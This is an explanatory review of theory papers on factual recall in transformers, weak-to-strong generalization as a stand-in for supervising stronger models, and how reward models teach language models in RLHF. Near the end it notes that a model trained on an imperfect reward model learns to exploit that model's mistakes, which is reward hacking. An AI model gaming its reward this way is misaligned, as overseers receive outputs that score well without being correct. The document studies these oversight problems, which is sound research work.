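In the hidden-graph task, the model estimates everything except the graph from the input sequence. Language models also answer questions using facts stored in their parameters. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study how many facts a transformer can store.

An associative memory stores pairs of vectors in a matrix. If input x has vector eₓ and its correct output has vector uₓ, the matrix is the sum of the products uₓeₓᵀ over all pairs. Multiplying this matrix by an input vector gives the correct output vector plus interference from the other pairs. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have inner products of about 1/√d, so each of the other pairs adds about 1/d to an output's score, with random sign. With N pairs, the interference is about √N/d, while the correct output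 scores about 1. Recall therefore works while N is well below d², provided different inputs have different outputs. For d = 1,000, ignoring logarithms, that allows about a million pairs in a matrix with a million entries. If the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, the limit would be 1,000 pairs.

A fact in this study consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. The model has to give the answer when the subject and relation appear among irrelevant tokens. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that one attention layer followed by an MLP (the ordinary neural network inside each transformer layer) can answer every question if either part has roughly as many parameters as there are facts. Attention also needs enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation. They also prove that no model can do much better. In experiments, the number of facts trained models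 stored grew in proportion to their total parameters.

Besides these results on what weights can store, the paper analyzes how a simplified attention layer trains. It proves that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model first learns to use only the relation. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it gives the capital of a random country. The paper calls this stage hallucination, and it ends when the model learns to use the subject too. The proof requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations and D is the number of possible answers per relation. With R = 4 and D = 8, that is 128 subjects, but the same stage appeared in an experiment with only 16.

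### Using stored facts in a new format

A prompt can also call for a stored fact without naming the relation. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, then recall the answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), by Huang, Nichani, Lee and colleagues, analyzes how a trained model learns to do this through further training (fine-tuning). The model's MLP already stores the facts and stays fixed, so fine-tuning changes only the attention.

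The head takes a weighted sum of the vectors of the two example subjects and their answers, and the MLP searches for a relation that fits. With equal weights, a relation that swaps the two answers fits just as well as the correct one, because the sum doesn't show which answer belongs to which subject. If v₁ and v₂ are the weights on the first subject and answer, and v₃ and v₄ those on the second, the correct relation's advantage over the swapped one is proportional to (v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄). This product is zero when each weight is 0.25, and 0.09 when the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The model can therefore distinguish the relations by attending more to one pair than to the other.

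In the smallest case, with three subjects, training provably first approaches the equal-weight solution, which is a saddle point. After a small random perturbation, it escapes and converges to weights that are equal within each pair but different across pairs. An induction head instead matches a token with its earlier occurrences. For n subjects, Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning reaches 99 percent accuracy with a number of training sequences that grows only as a power of log n. In experiments, 8 sequences were often enough.

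Training needs so few examples partly because the theoretical model has only 13 trainable attention scores. The training data also includes the correct relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, this restricted model can't exceed 1/3 accuracy. The proof relies on a specially constructed MLP, but the same attention pattern appeared in experiments with an MLP that had learned the facts in pretraining.

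Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, tested a similar division of labor without building the memory by hand. They pretrained a two-layer transformer on sequences about 256 artificial subjects, each with 8 types of attribute, and used filler tokens to indicate the type. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero when the prompt contained only subject-attribute pairs. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half the subjects, it also answered well for the other half, whose facts it had seen only in pretraining.

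## When a strong model outperforms its weaker teacher

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their outputs, and those judgments become less reliable as the models' knowledge exceeds that of their judges. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a weak model in place of the human. They fine-tuned a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger pretrained model on those labels alone. A GPT-4 student outperformed its GPT-2 teacher on language tasks, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. The result is surprising because the training rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

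In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues, including Lee, explain how a strong model can outperform its weaker teacher even on tasks that both can handle. The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, among Lee's funders.

### The student's error formula

Dong and colleagues treat fine-tuning as linear regression on the features a pretrained model computes from each input. This is justified in the kernel regime, where fine-tuning barely changes the features. The teacher first fits n true labels, each with random noise of variance σ². It then labels N new inputs, and the student fits those labels using its own features.

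The intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s count the feature directions that the weak teacher and the strong student, respectively, need to represent the task. Earlier experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer. The correlation dimension d_sw measures how much the two sets of directions overlap by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. A direction that both models share adds 1, a pair at 45 degrees adds 0.5, and a perpendicular pair adds nothing.

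A model's expected squared error has two parts. Variance is the part that comes from the random noise in the labels. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many draws of that noise, and here it arises because the features can't represent the target exactly. For Gaussian features and n > d_w + 1, the variances are

teacher: σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)]

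A small example shows where the two terms in the student's formula come from. Suppose the teacher uses features x₁ and x₂ and the student uses x₁ and x₃, all independent with variance 1. Label noise has given the teacher an error of 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂, so its mean squared error is 0.25. The student can express 0.3x₁ exactly, so it copies that part however many labels it gets. Neither of its features is correlated with x₂, so 0.4x₂ acts like independent random noise in its labels. A regression on d_s features and N examples fits only a fraction d_s/N of such noise. With two features and 100 labels, that is 2 percent of 0.16, or about 0.003. Adding the 0.09 from the copied part gives the student a mean squared error of about 0.093.

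In the general formula, the teacher's variance is spread evenly over its d_w directions. The student inherits the share in the overlap in full and a fraction d_s/N of the rest. (This counts errors on the N inputs the student trained on. On fresh inputs the fraction is slightly larger.)

### A worked example

This example uses σ² = 0.01, d_s = 100, d_w = 200, n = 400 and N = 10,000. Performance gap recovery, introduced by Burns and colleagues, is the improvement from teacher to student divided by the improvement from teacher to a strong model that has true labels for all the data. The table includes only variance.

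| Model | Variance | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 0.0101 | 0 |
| Student, overlap 10 | 0.0006 | 0.95 |
| Student, overlap 90 | 0.0046 | 0.55 |
| Strong model trained on the 400 true labels | 0.0033 | 0.67 |
| Strong model trained on 10,400 true labels | 0.0001 | 1 |

With an overlap of 90, the student still has less than half the teacher's variance, but it does worse than the same strong model trained directly on the 400 true labels. In this example, weak-to-strong training is better than direct training only if the overlap is below about 65. Adding teacher labels changes little, since even an unlimited number would only lower the variance at an overlap of 90 to 0.0045.

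### Testing the formula

Dong and colleagues first tested the formula on synthetic regression problems with the same σ², d_s and d_w. The errors, averaged over 40 runs, matched the predictions. At an overlap of 10, the student beat both the teacher and direct training for moderate n and large N. As n grew further, direct training overtook the student, because label noise matters less with more data while the student still inherits the teacher's bias. At an overlap of 90, the student beat only the teacher.

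When they lowered σ² to 0.0004, about the size of the two models' approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat even the teacher. The theory allows for this because its upper bound on the student's bias is the teacher's bias plus the student's approximation error, so the student can do worse than the teacher if there is little variance to remove.

The noise in the main runs is very large compared with the target function, whose mean square is only about 0.0003. With n = 400 and N = 10,000, always predicting zero would give a lower error than both the teacher and the student at either overlap. The runs confirm the algebra but don't show that the student has learned anything useful.

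Dong and colleagues ran a more realistic test on UTKFace, which contains 23,708 face photographs labeled with ages from 0 to 116. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and the teachers were five ResNet image classifiers of different sizes. They froze each model's features and fitted only a linear layer. Adding random noise to the age labels raised the share of the gap that the student recovered, as expected if the student's advantage comes from averaging out label noise. The recovered share fell as n grew, and increasing N had diminishing returns.

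Dong and colleagues also report that students did better when the overlap was a smaller fraction of d_w, but that evidence is much weaker because of how they estimated the overlap. CLIP and the ResNets represent an image as lists of numbers that differ in length and share no coordinates, so the researchers matched the lists with a random rotation, which erases any real alignment. All five reported overlaps are within 0.2 percent of d_s·d_w/D, the value expected for two unrelated random subspaces of a D-dimensional space, where D is the length of the shorter list. For ResNet50, the formula gives 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1, and the reported overlap is 301.06. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of overlap from other differences between the teachers. Correlating the two models' features across the same photographs would have measured the real overlap.

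A third test fine-tuned all the weights of small language models on movie-review sentiment, with BERT models as teachers and Electra (about 110 million parameters) as the student. Randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the training labels again raised the recovered share.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that differences between models help. Goel and colleagues measured how similar language models are by how often they agree, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each 90 percent accurate must agree on at least 80 percent of yes-or-no questions. Strong models gained more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two models were less similar. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that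 continues, a student could average out fewer of its teacher's errors.

### Errors that don't average out

A human supervisor's most worrying errors may be systematic. Suppose raters consistently prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If the student has a feature for confidence, this preference works like 0.3x₁ in the small example, and the student learns it however many labels it gets. The student learned the error in that example because its features could express it, and the error didn't have to be random. Random label noise is a favorable case because it spreads over all the teacher's directions, so some of it usually falls outside the overlap, while a systematic error can lie entirely inside it.

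Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into an exact rule that makes no assumption about where the errors come from. For a student that finds the best linear fit to the teacher's labels, with unlimited data,

gain = (mean square of the teacher's error that the student can't express) − A

Here A is the error the student would still have after training on perfect labels. In the small example, A is zero if the target depends only on x₁ and x₃, and the gain is 0.16.

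The rule is hard to use because the teacher's error is unknown. Li and Cai show that unlabeled data can't determine whether the student will outperform the teacher. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, and the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, these errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The student does worse than the teacher in the first case and better in the second, even though the inputs, the teacher's predictions and the trained student are identical in both.

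Some true labels are therefore necessary, though perhaps not many, because choosing the best weighting of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. These results cover squared error and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

### Can a student correct its teacher's bias?

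Several later theories describe students that reduce bias as well as variance. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun study images made of patches. Some images contain an easy signal for the correct class, some contain a hard signal, and some contain both. The teacher is a linear network that can't use the hard signal, so it guesses at random on images with only that signal. When an image has both, the teacher uses the easy signal to label it correctly. The nonlinear student learns the hard signal from these correctly labeled images. It can then reach nearly zero test error, even though its predictions differ from some of its training labels.

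In experiments by Oh and colleagues, continuing to train the student until it matched every label brought its test error back close to the teacher's. Their teacher's errors on the hard images are random, so they don't push the student toward any particular wrong answer. A teacher that consistently mislabeled those images would be a more difficult test.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study how fast error falls as the amount of data grows. The teacher and student both apply ridge regression to random features. The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's, whether variance or bias dominates the teacher's error. The student can achieve the best possible rate even when the teacher's error never approaches zero. But the student can't improve the rate if the teacher's size and penalty are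 already optimal, so part of its advantage comes from compensating for a badly tuned teacher.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relates the gain to the misfit, which is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The student's expected error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, plus a remainder. In the small example with unlimited labels, the misfit is 0.16, which equals the drop in error from 0.25 to 0.09. The inequality also holds for losses used in classification. The remainder matters because a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong. The remainder is zero when the student predicts the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, but this average is generally impossible to compute.

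Dong and colleagues' formula implies that a student with exactly the teacher's features gains nothing, since then d_s = d_w = d_sw and the two variances are equal. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that such a student can still outperform the teacher if it has fewer labels than features. It then has too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, and for an intermediate number of labels it loses more of the teacher's noise than of the teacher's signal. With too many labels, it copies the noise as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models, where Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. In Dong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, more teacher labels never hurt, because the formula assumes that the student already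 has enough labels to determine its fit.

Linear regression on fixed features also doesn't capture Burns and colleagues' finding that students did better when all their weights could change. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) propose that the teacher's labels elicit knowledge the student already has. In their model, pretraining has identified an s-dimensional subspace that contains the feature for a task, but not the feature's exact direction. The weak teacher has nearly learned that direction. Training on the teacher's outputs lets the student find it with about s^(3/2) samples, regardless of the full input dimension, which is 1,000 samples for s = 100 if logarithmic factors are ignored.

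The student also keeps its features for other tasks if it has enough neurons devoted to them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on the task itself, because the teacher's error limits the guaranteed accuracy.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Many developers use a different kind of teacher to align language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores outputs, then train the language model to get higher scores. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang, Lee and colleagues prove that a language model can learn extremely slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model.

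Suppose a language model produces three outputs with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the outputs perfectly. The gradient for each output's softmax score is the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, the same rule as for attention scores. For the best output, the gradient is 0.167 with the first reward model and 0.0033 with the second, so learning starts 50 times more slowly with the second. Rescaling the rewards doesn't necessarily help, because a reward model can spread its scores widely overall and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce.

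Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the language model's own outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting where the language model has a separate trainable parameter for each output, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but gives one good output a much higher score than the rest.

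They tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model as the true reward in place of human preferences. One teacher ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores, with a reward variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with teachers that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the model's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, some of these less accurate teachers even worked better than the true reward itself.

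The reward model's accuracy still matters in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the experiments, the average of accuracy and reward variance predicted early gains in true reward better than either one alone.

The best teacher also depends on the student here. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model varied with the language model. A benchmark that ranks reward models by accuracy alone can't capture this. Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only picks the best of several finished outputs. The size of the score differences doesn't matter then, because no training takes place, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.
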